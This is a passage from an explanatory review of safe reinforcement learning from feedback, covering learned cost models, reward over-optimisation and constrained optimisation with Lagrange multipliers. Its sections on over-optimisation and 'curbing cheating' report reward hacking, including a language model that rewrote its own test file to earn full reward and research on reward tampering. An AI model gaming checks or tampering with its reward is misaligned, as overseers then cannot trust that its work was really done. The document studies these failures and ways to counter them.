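Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that this repair fails. If a prompt has k answers, annotators can compare k(k − 1)/2 pairs but label only k answers, so ten answers allow 45 comparisons but only 10 labels. Comparing two safe answers raises the cost of the slightly worse one, and they argue that enough comparisons will raise it above zero.

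Their counterexample has two safe answers. They fix the cost of the safer one at −0.9 and call the other's cost c. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on c is

−N log σ(c + 0.9) − K log σ(−c)

The comparisons push c up and the labels push it down. The two balance when

N/K = σ(c) × (1 + exp(c + 0.9))

At c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 1.95. Five answers give ten comparisons and five labels, a ratio of 2, so the balance point is slightly above 0.1 and the model classifies a safe answer as unsafe.

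The counterexample's arithmetic is correct, but its loss differs from the one in Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF loss includes both answers' labels for every pair, so five answers produce ten comparisons and twenty label terms. Each answer takes part in four comparisons, and its label also counts four times. With equal counts, the balance point in the example becomes σ(c) = σ(−c − 0.9), which gives c = −0.45, on the safe side. Adding answers doesn't change this, because an answer's comparisons and label terms increase together. The counterexample also has the second answer losing all ten comparisons, but it takes part in only four.

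Ji and colleagues write the loss slightly differently, averaging comparisons over pairs and labels over answers. For any single answer, comparisons then carry twice the weight of labels, however many answers there are. Putting a ratio of 2 into the example gives c of about 0.12, which seems to support the objection, but only because the example fixes the safer answer's cost at −0.9. A real cost model can lower both costs. Costs of −2 and −1 put both answers on the safe side and in the right order, and costs of −20 and −10 do so with almost no loss. Such costs exist whenever annotators rank every safe answer as less harmful than every unsafe one, as the annotation rules for *BeaverTails* require.

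In a second example, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a loss of 12.2 for a pair of answers that the cost model already ranks correctly. The example puts the safe answer where Safe RLHF's formula expects the more harmful one. Swapping them gives a loss of about 0.44.

Such cost models may still be inaccurate, because a network can't set each answer's cost freely and its labels contain mistakes. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's model on a safe reply telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The model gave this reply a cost of 0.80, on the unsafe side, and gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They suspect that the model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. The number of comparisons may not be the cause of this fault.

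Their cost model uses only labels, and they combine it with a hinge penalty, which is zero within the limit and grows with the amount over it. The model matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time on their own test set. It was trained on only 2,500 examples, and they acknowledge that its binary labels don't indicate severity. *BSO* (2026) similarly uses comparisons for helpfulness and a separate safe or unsafe label on each answer.

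Dropping the comparisons may also discard useful information. Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and trained a language model to lower either the highest or the average probability of harm they gave. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers more harmless than the original model's in 64.50% and 59.07% of cases, respectively, compared with 82.57% for the cost model that used rankings. A classifier may give two safe answers almost the same probability, so training does little to favor the safer one. But the experiment does not settle whether rankings are necessary, because one good general classifier might perform better than 14 narrow ones.

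### Learning the limit as well as the cost

In robotics, a developer may not know how to calculate the cost or where to set its limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, infer both from judgements of whole episodes. An annotator says which of two episodes is safer and whether each is acceptable. As in Safe RLHF, the learned cost should be below zero for acceptable episodes and above zero for the others. A limit of zero on the average learned cost then replaces the unknown limit.

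Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model tends to set this limit too loosely. Real costs are often skewed because a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit more, so a few episodes have far higher costs than the rest. The model learns the order of the episodes but spreads their costs roughly symmetrically, so it underestimates the worst ones. Their remedy, called a dead zone, trains the model to give unsafe episodes costs above some positive number δ instead of just above zero.

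The invented figures below describe a policy that produces seven safe episodes for every three unsafe ones. The true limit is 20 and the learned limit is 0.

| | Each safe episode | Each unsafe episode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 50 | 22 |
| Learned cost | −2 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Learned cost with a dead zone | −2 | 5 | 0.1 |

The policy breaks the true limit but passes under the ordinary model. Adding the dead zone raises the cost of the unsafe episodes enough that the policy fails.

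Now suppose each unsafe episode costs 30 instead of 50. The true average falls to 16 and the policy is feasible. A careful annotator would still give the same rankings and labels, so the dead zone would still reject the policy. The size of δ is therefore an assumption about how much unsafe episodes cost, and the judgements cannot confirm it. During training, Li and colleagues adjust δ until the share of episodes with a positive learned cost matches the share that annotators call unsafe. That share is 30% whether an unsafe episode costs 30 or 50, so the adjustment cannot distinguish the two cases.

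The dead zone helped in their experiments, which used six simulated robot tasks with known costs so that they could check the learned limits. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry cost model, the average true cost exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. On the three navigation tasks, it was 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8, against limits of 20, 35 and 40. With the dead zone and their other changes, all six averages were within the limit, and the three navigation costs fell to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. The agents earned somewhat less task reward on every task.

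A cost model's accuracy can be a misleading guide to safety. In the hardest navigation task, a robot must press the right button among moving obstacles. The ordinary model classified 82% of episodes correctly and the new one 80%. Yet the policy trained with the ordinary model exceeded the true cost limit by more than a quarter, even though its average learned cost was −0.5, within the learned limit. This can happen because accuracy measures only how many episodes the model places on the right side of zero, while the average cost also depends on how far from zero it places them.

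These were favourable conditions. A program generated the judgements from the true costs, without mistakes, and each method had 20,000. The episodes used for the first stage came from an agent that had trained with the true cost. On the two tasks used to compare several values of δ, 1 worked best, while 2 made the agents too cautious. A developer without the true costs could not have made that comparison.

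### Asking about harm directly

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show an evaluator a stretch of behaviour and ask whether anything unsafe happened in it, rather than asking for a comparison. Their method learns a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and 0 for each safe one. The developer chooses a cost limit beforehand. A limit of 40 allows an average of 40 unsafe steps per episode, however serious each one is.

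A label for a whole segment does not show which step was unsafe. The method gives every step its segment's label, then treats a kind of step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose the disk agent opens an old project folder in 100 segments and goes on to delete a needed file in 60 of them. Opening the folder is harmless, but the method will give it a cost of 1. If the evaluator makes no mistakes and the data cover every kind of step, the method also gives a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, because such steps appear only in unsafe segments. Chirra and colleagues prove that under these conditions the learned cost is never below the true cost, so any policy that meets the limit on learned cost also meets it on true cost.

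This method makes agents too cautious, and more so when the labelled segments are longer. On the navigation tasks, Chirra and colleagues asked for a label on every step. In a task where a simple robot had to reach a goal, their agent averaged 35.1 unsafe steps against a limit of 40 and earned nearly as much reward as the best agent trained on the known cost. Li and colleagues later tested the same method on a similar task with a limit of 20. The agent's cost was only 8.2, but its reward was 5.8, about a quarter of what the agent trained on the true cost earned. They attribute this to feedback being given on longer segments. Labelling single steps avoids the problem but takes far more of the evaluator's time.

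Chirra and colleagues also used a program in place of human evaluators, so they did not test their guarantee against human error. If an evaluator overlooks an unsafe step often enough, the step will appear in more segments labeled "safe" than "unsafe", and the method will give it a cost of zero.

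## What happens when training exploits errors in the learned score?

A preference model or cost model can judge most answers correctly and still be a poor training target, because developers measure its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but training changes which answers the policy gives. Researchers use the term over-optimisation when the score rises during training while true quality falls.

### How the score and the quality come apart

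At the start of training, the policy's answers resemble the ones that annotators compared, so the preference model's scores are roughly right. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the preference model overrates them. As training continues, the policy gives more answers unlike any the annotators saw, and the preference model tends to make larger errors on those answers.

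In an invented example, a language model gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and a bizarre one 0.1% of the time. The answers' true qualities are 0, 2 and −5, respectively. The preference model scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the bizarre one a score of 5, because its training data contained nothing similar. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

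| Weight β on the KL penalty | Share of bizarre answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 77.6% | 4.26 | −3.50 |

Lowering β from 1.5 to 1 nearly doubles the score, but by then true quality has started to fall. At β = 0.5, most answers are bizarre. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example with five possible outputs, in which true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger.

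### The 2022 experiments and what followed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much to use throughout training. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

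The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early improvement and b the damage from over-optimisation, and both depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

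Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from the starting model. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending training early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

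The gold model is a learned model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate preference model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. But a developer still can't easily calculate from the amount of data alone how far to train. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the number of comparisons.

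Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the proxy's training data, because random noise in the scores does not explain it. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. By contrast, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping.

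Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They divided a policy's answers during training into unfamiliar ones, which contained a token that would be very unlikely at that point in the proxy's training data, and familiar ones, which did not. In three training runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76% of comparisons involving familiar answers, but only 58 to 62% of those involving unfamiliar ones. The share of unfamiliar answers grew as training went on.

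A common precaution is to train several preference models and use the lowest score, one of the approaches in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). This works when the models make different mistakes. Policies trained this way still over-optimised in most of the experiments by Dai, Chen and colleagues, probably because all the models overrated the same unfamiliar answers.

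### Rare answers with enormous scores

In the invented example, a strong enough KL penalty kept bizarre answers rare. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors are heavy-tailed, every fixed penalty weight allows some policies to do arbitrarily well on the penalised objective while being no more useful than the starting model. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

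Suppose the starting model's chance of giving an answer with a score above some large number t is 1/t². A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Since 10/t × t = 10, its average score rises by at least about 10. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × log( (10/t) / (1/t²) ) = (10/t) × log(10t)

The divergence is about 0.01 at t = 10,000 and about 0.0002 at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain the extra 10 points with almost no penalty by choosing rarer answers with higher scores. If those scores come from errors, its answers are no better than before. With a light tail, such as a chance of exp(−t), the divergence would stay near 10 however large t was, and the penalty would work as intended.

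The example also shows that a small KL divergence can allow a large increase in rare harm. At t = 10,000, the divergence is only 0.01, but the new policy gives one of these answers once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 100 million for the starting model. That increase would be dangerous if the answer were a command that wipes a disk.

More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors don't seem to be independent. When they scored 16,000 answers from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter preference model, the scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit at a low KL divergence. Using the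 best text from that search for 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. Its worst case can't occur if the reward has an upper limit.

### A limit on a misread cost

A safety limit is vulnerable to the same errors when a learned model estimates the harm. Suppose the disk company no longer knows its agent's true rates of harm and uses a cost model to estimate them. The model estimates Bold's probability of harm as 0.08 instead of 0.20 but is correct about the other two policies. Under a limit of 0.10, Bold appears feasible and earns the most task reward, so a constrained learner adopts it outright. A Lagrange multiplier can't prevent this, because it rises only while the estimated cost is above the limit.

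A weighted sum also wrongly selects Bold. At a weight of 40, Bold scores 10 − 40 × 0.08 = 6.8, against 4 for Cautious and 2 for Middling. With the correct rate of 0.2, Bold would have scored 2, and Cautious would have had the highest score. Both methods give the company an agent that deletes a needed file in one episode out of five, twice the limit, while the measured rate is 0.08.

The company could leave a safety margin, but it has to be large enough to cover the error. If the company lowers the limit on measured harm to 0.05, the agent can use Bold in 62.5% of episodes and Cautious in the rest. Measured harm is then 0.05, but true harm is 0.125. To keep true harm at 0.10, the company would have to set the measured limit at 0.04, which it can calculate only if it knows that the model underestimates Bold's harm by a factor of 2.5.

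Training also makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose it can reach 100 policies that all exceed the true limit, and the cost model correctly rejects 95 of them. If any of the other five earns more reward than every policy within the true limit, training will select one of those five. Similarly, Li and colleagues' button-pressing robot stayed within the learned limit but exceeded the true one by more than a quarter.

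People can catch the error by checking the finished agent's work. In 200 episodes, Bold would harm a colleague about 40 times, while the cost model predicts 16.

### Stopping where the score stops being useful

If a learned score is a good guide only up to some level, a developer can try to find that level and stop there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, did this with constrained training. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the line resembled what a person had written, and another checked whether both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged automatic measures of word overlap and variety. They chose this average because it showed over-optimisation, and did not intend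 it to match human judgement.

They trained on each reward alone and recorded its proxy point, the score at which quality began to fall. Because the rewards are correlated, raising one changes the other's proxy point. They therefore fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores and took its highest point, 0.23 for similarity and 0.48 for intent. These joint values worked better than the two proxy points found separately.

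The most direct way to use a proxy point is as a cap. One version of the paper's method maximised a weighted sum of the rewards while keeping each score below its proxy point. The scores stayed below the caps, but training was less stable and quality was lower than with the paper's best methods.

The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. When a score is too high, its weight becomes negative, so training pushes the score back down. Another version, which only required each score to reach its proxy point, did almost as well, though its intent score drifted past that point.

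Both versions beat a weighted sum whose fixed weights came from the best of ten trial runs, the same number of runs used to find the proxy points. The exact-target version remained more stable than the weighted sum when both trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced quality, so a developer needs to find them fairly precisely. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets during a single run by checking quality at intervals. With three rewards, this beat tuned fixed weights while using a third of the total training steps.

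All of these methods need some access to true quality, such as occasional human ratings. Holding the score at a target also doesn't determine which answers produce it. In the earlier example, a policy has an average score of 1 whether it gives the good answer half the time or the bizarre answer 20% of the time, with ordinary answers otherwise. Its true quality is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

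Dai, Chen and colleagues later found a problem of this kind when they tried the exact-target method on a 7-billion-parameter language model with a single learned preference score. They chose the proxy point by tracking the gold score in several earlier runs and taking the most cautious value. The method held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing and answer length varied unpredictably. Their own method, which gives the lowest possible value to tokens that the proxy's training data would almost never contain, kept improving the gold score and ended with the highest gold score in the comparison.

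They were testing a method that competed with their own and had changed how the multipliers were restricted, so the experiment did not exactly repeat the earlier one. It still shows that quality can change while the proxy score stays steady.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A simpler precaution is to cap the reward for any answer. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares each new answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. The reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the new answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. Training gains little from pursuing extreme scores, because raising an answer's lead over the reference from 0 to 3 points adds about 0.45 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 10 adds less than 0.05.

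Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward. They then had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained model's answers with those the model gave before reinforcement learning. After adjusting for answer length, they found that the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons with the ordinary preference score and 70.8% with the bounded reward. However, limiting each score to within one standard deviation of the mean gave a win rate of 0%, so not every bound works.

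In the same experiments, increasing the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score but improved the win rate, so a KL penalty can help in practice even without a guarantee. The bounded reward helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues think much of the improvement under PPO came from stabilizing the critic's predictions.

Adding a bounded score to a task reward limits how far one can offset the other. If passing the tests earns 1 and the bounded score has a weight of 0.5, an answer that fails earns at most 0.5, so good style can't make up for failing. But every answer that passes earns at least 1, however harmful the preference model rates it. The bound also shrinks the differences among bad answers. An answer 3 points worse than the reference has a bounded score of about 0.05, and one 10 points worse has a score of almost 0. At a weight of 0.5, going from bad to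 disastrous lowers the reward by less than 0.025.

### Can a learned signal curb cheating?

Agents can also exploit errors in the task reward by passing the checker without doing the job. Adding a learned signal might discourage this, but the evidence is mixed. A 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic found that preference training for harmlessness barely changed how often a language model tampered with its own reward.

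*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success in a simple test. A language model with 3 billion parameters had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returned one file with its solution and another with the test, which it was supposed to leave unchanged. The reward came from running the returned test, so the model could earn the full reward by rewriting the test. Ordinary training on this reward produced a cheating rate above 96%, with or without a KL penalty. The paper's method reduced the rate to 1% and raised the share of problems the model really solved from 20% to 60%.

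The method trains another network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's answers from example answers, which in this experiment came from OpenAI's o4-mini model. An answer that passes the test gets a reward equal to the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the examples, and an answer that fails gets a reward of zero.

The discriminator also keeps learning as the policy changes. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the policy's work. A preference model trained only once can't adapt like this. Gao and colleagues earlier calculated that retraining the preference model k times over a total distance d would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k, if a and b stayed the same each time.

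The discriminator scores the whole returned answer, so it can detect an altered test. The KL penalty is computed token by token, and a rewritten test can share most of its text with a legitimate one, so the penalty for cheating can remain small.

Multiplying the two signals can also reward honest work more than cheating in cases where adding them does the reverse. Suppose the discriminator scores honest answers 0.5 and cheating answers 0.02. The model can honestly solve 20% of the problems, while cheating always gets the full task reward of 1. Adding the signals gives honest work an average reward of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and cheating 1 + 0.02 = 1.02. Multiplying them gives honest work 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and cheating 1 × 0.02 = 0.02. In the team's experiments, multiplication worked much better than addition on the number problems. The choice made little difference when they trained models to fix bugs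 in the style of human programmers, a task where the two signals conflicted less.

Cheating on the number problems was easy to detect because it visibly changed a file that should have stayed the same. The examples also contained cheating, but only in about 10% of cases. If cheating had been as common in the examples as in the policy's answers, the discriminator would have had no basis for giving it a lower score.

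## How does constrained optimisation enforce a limit?

A fixed weight did not work for the disk company because the right weight depended on facts about the agent that the company did not know. In constrained optimisation, the company states its limit and the training algorithm searches for the weight. The cost still has to measure harm correctly, so we again assume that it does.

### A cost and a limit in place of a weight

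A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more costs and a limit on each. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which its publisher Routledge describes as a study of one controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this framework to train neural networks. With a single cost, the problem is to

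maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the average return of policy π, J_C(π) is the same kind of sum over costs, and d is the safety limit.

The designer now supplies a cost and a limit, which can be in units people understand, such as needed files deleted per episode. A weight is meaningful only within a particular training set-up. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, penalised a simulated running robot for the torque in its motors. A fixed weight of 0.1 cut average torque to 14% and left the robot with almost no task reward. *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a reproduction with different code, in which the robot still ran with a weight ten times as large, at an average torque of about 39%. A torque limit of 25% would have meant the same thing in both programs.

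Discounting can make a limit harder to interpret, however. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for only a twentieth as much as one at the start, so a discounted limit of 10 doesn't mean ten collisions per episode. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) instead sets its limits on the undiscounted cost of an episode.

### From a limit to a moving weight

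The usual way to solve the constrained problem starts with a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. The formula can be read as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the task reward. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest task reward.

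Training algorithms work in the opposite order. They hold λ still while they improve the policy, then adjust λ. At a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning on task reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Improve the policy at the current λ.
2. Measure the policy's cost and replace λ with λ + η × (J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative.

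The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. If the policy with the highest task reward is within the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and the cost no longer affects training.

### The disk agent with a multiplier

Suppose the disk company starts with a multiplier of 0 and a step size of 40, and that training finds the best policy at every multiplier. Bold scores highest when the multiplier is below 30, and Cautious scores highest when it is above 30. Bold's harm is 0.10 over the limit, so each update with Bold raises the multiplier by 40 × 0.10 = 4. Cautious's harm is 0.10 under the limit, so each update with Cautious lowers the multiplier by 4.

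| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Harm minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Bold | +0.10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Bold | +0.10 | 8 |
| … | … | Bold | +0.10 | … |
| 8 | 28 | Bold | +0.10 | 32 |
| 9 | 32 | Cautious | −0.10 | 28 |
| 10 | 28 | Bold | +0.10 | 32 |

From then on, the multiplier alternates between 28 and 32, and the policy alternates between Bold and Cautious. Over each pair of rounds, the average task reward is 7 and the average harm is 0.10, although neither policy has those figures on its own. Middling also has a harm of 0.10, but its task reward is only 6.

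If Bold earns 20 instead of 10, the company doesn't need to change anything. The multiplier keeps rising past 32 because Bold still scores highest and exceeds the limit. After 20 updates it reaches 80, where Bold and Cautious tie, and it then stays within 4 of that value. Task reward then averages 12 and harm averages 0.10. A fixed weight of 40 failed after the same change.

The multiplier also reflects past violations. Each update adds 40 times the excess over the limit, so until the multiplier reaches zero, it equals 40 times the total excess so far. After 100 rounds it is 32, so the total excess is 0.8, the average excess is 0.008, and the average harm is 0.108. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess must shrink towards zero.

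### When the best multiplier gives the best feasible reward

In the disk example, with d = 0.10, the Lagrangian is 4 + 0.1λ for Cautious, 6 for Middling and 10 − 0.1λ for Bold. The highest of these is 10 at λ = 0, 8 at λ = 20, 7 at λ = 30 and 8 at λ = 40. A feasible policy's Lagrangian is never below its task reward, so each maximum is an upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn. The best multiplier is λ = 30, which gives the lowest bound, 7. The agent can earn 7 by choosing Bold in half of its episodes and Cautious in the other half.

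Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the best feasible reward, as it does here. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for CMDPs with bounded rewards, if some policy stays strictly within the limit and the policy may be any rule for choosing actions at random.

The requirement of a policy strictly inside the limit, known as Slater's condition, stops the best multiplier from being infinite. If a policy has some slack, the best multiplier is at most

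(best feasible reward − that policy's reward) / slack

Cautious has a slack of 0.10, which gives (7 − 4)/0.10 = 30, exactly the right multiplier. A tiny slack may require a huge multiplier, and a limit of zero harm allows no slack at all. The disk company could still use any weight above 30. But if another agent can gain √h in task reward by accepting a small harm h, its best choice at any weight λ is h = 1/(4λ²), so no finite weight brings harm to zero. If no policy meets the limit, the multiplier rises forever.

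The best feasible policy may need randomness. If the disk company insisted on a single policy for all episodes, the best feasible reward would be Middling's 6, while the lowest bound would still be 7. With one limit, a random mixture of two deterministic policies is enough under mild conditions. But designers may have good reasons to refuse such a mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that random choices make a self-driving car's behaviour harder to explain and account for. It also shows that without randomness, even checking whether any policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem.

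A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so training may fall somewhat short of this ideal. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, bound the shortfall. Suppose that for any policy, the network can come within ε of its action probabilities in every state, adding up the differences over all actions. The loss is then at most

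(B + λ) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B is the largest reward per step and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With B = 1, λ = 30, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 3.1, when the largest possible return is 100. This covers only what the network can represent, and training may still fail to find the best network.

Strong duality can also fail when the designer is unsure how the environment works and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap. The gap disappears when only one environment is possible.

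### Why it works although the problem is not convex

Strong duality usually relies on convexity, which roughly means that averaging two solutions gives a result at least as good as the average of their results. Averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't guarantee this, because an early choice affects which later choices the agent gets to make, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an agent opens an old folder with probability p and, once inside, deletes a needed file with the same probability, so harm happens with probability p². Harm never happens at p = 0 and always happens at p = 1, an average of 0.5, but the averaged policy, p = 0.5, causes harm with probability 0.25. The averaged policy does better than the average here, but it would do worse if deleting the file were the task.

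The proof avoids this problem by describing a policy by how often each state and action occur together. This is the occupancy measure:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t)

The average return is then the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the average cost has the same form. Both are linear in the occupancy measure ρ, so averaging two policies' occupancy measures also averages their returns and costs.

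A single policy can produce any such average. In each state, it takes action a with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of that state. In the folder example, averaging the two extreme policies gives a frequency of 0.5 for opening the folder and 0.5 for deleting a file. The new policy therefore opens the folder with probability 0.5 and always deletes a file once inside, for a harm of 0.5. Because policies can be averaged this way, the best feasible reward is a concave function of the limit, so each equal relaxation of the limit gains no more than the one before it. Paternain and colleagues derive strong duality from this concavity.

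For a small task with known probabilities, a designer can find the frequencies ρ(s, a) by solving a linear program, which software can do exactly, without using a multiplier. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that this program and its Lagrangian counterpart have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. A robot or language model has far too many states for a linear program, so developers train a policy and a multiplier instead.

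*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from strong duality that constrained learning is, in principle, hardly more difficult than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from finding the multiplier. In practice, the step size also limits accuracy. In the second paper by Paternain and colleagues, the part of the error due to the step size is at most half the step size times the largest squared excess. For the disk agent, this bound is 40 × 0.10²/2 = 0.2, and the highest Lagrangian value at multipliers of 28 and 32 is indeed 7.2 instead of 7. A step size of 4 would cut the error to 0.02, but the multiplier would need about 75 updates to reach 30, and the agent would use Bold throughout those updates.

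### Giving feedback at every step

A critic, which predicts future reward, can learn from each step because a discounted return equals the current reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Some costs don't split up this way. For example, a robot's average torque over an episode is known only at the end, so the critic has to learn from whole episodes, which is slow and noisy.

Tessler and colleagues designed Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) to deal with this. At every step, the critic and the policy learn from the penalised reward r − λc, where c is the torque at that step. The multiplier λ, which sets the penalty's weight, is still adjusted using the original constraint, the limit on average torque over whole episodes. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the slower ones stay nearly fixed while each one learns.

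This process provably reaches a feasible policy, meaning one within the limit, if every policy whose discounted penalty can't be lowered by small changes is also feasible. One example is a robot that can always reduce its torque to zero, which satisfies both the penalty and the limit. Without this assumption, training may settle on a policy that breaks the limit. On six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%, average torque ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly over the limit on three.

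*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports success on one of these robots, but only after the multiplier's learning rate had become higher than the policy's, whereas the proof assumes it is lower. The proof's assumptions are therefore not always necessary. Designers no longer have to choose a weight, but they may still have to tune how quickly it changes.

### Keeping each update within the limit

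A multiplier rises only after the policy has broken the limit. The disk agent used Bold for the first eight rounds, which would be unacceptable if it were learning on colleagues' files. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar delay with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around update 350. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Starting with a very high multiplier kept simpler robots safe but could greatly reduce their task reward.

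Their own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), applies the limit inside every update. It uses advantages, which measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the current policy's average in the same state. From runs of the current policy, the algorithm estimates these advantages and then looks for the new policy that

- has the highest average reward advantage,
- has an estimated cost, J_C(current policy) + (average cost advantage)/(1 − γ), of at most d, and
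- lies within a small KL divergence δ of the current policy.

The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable. CPO computes new multipliers for each update, so they don't have to build up gradually.

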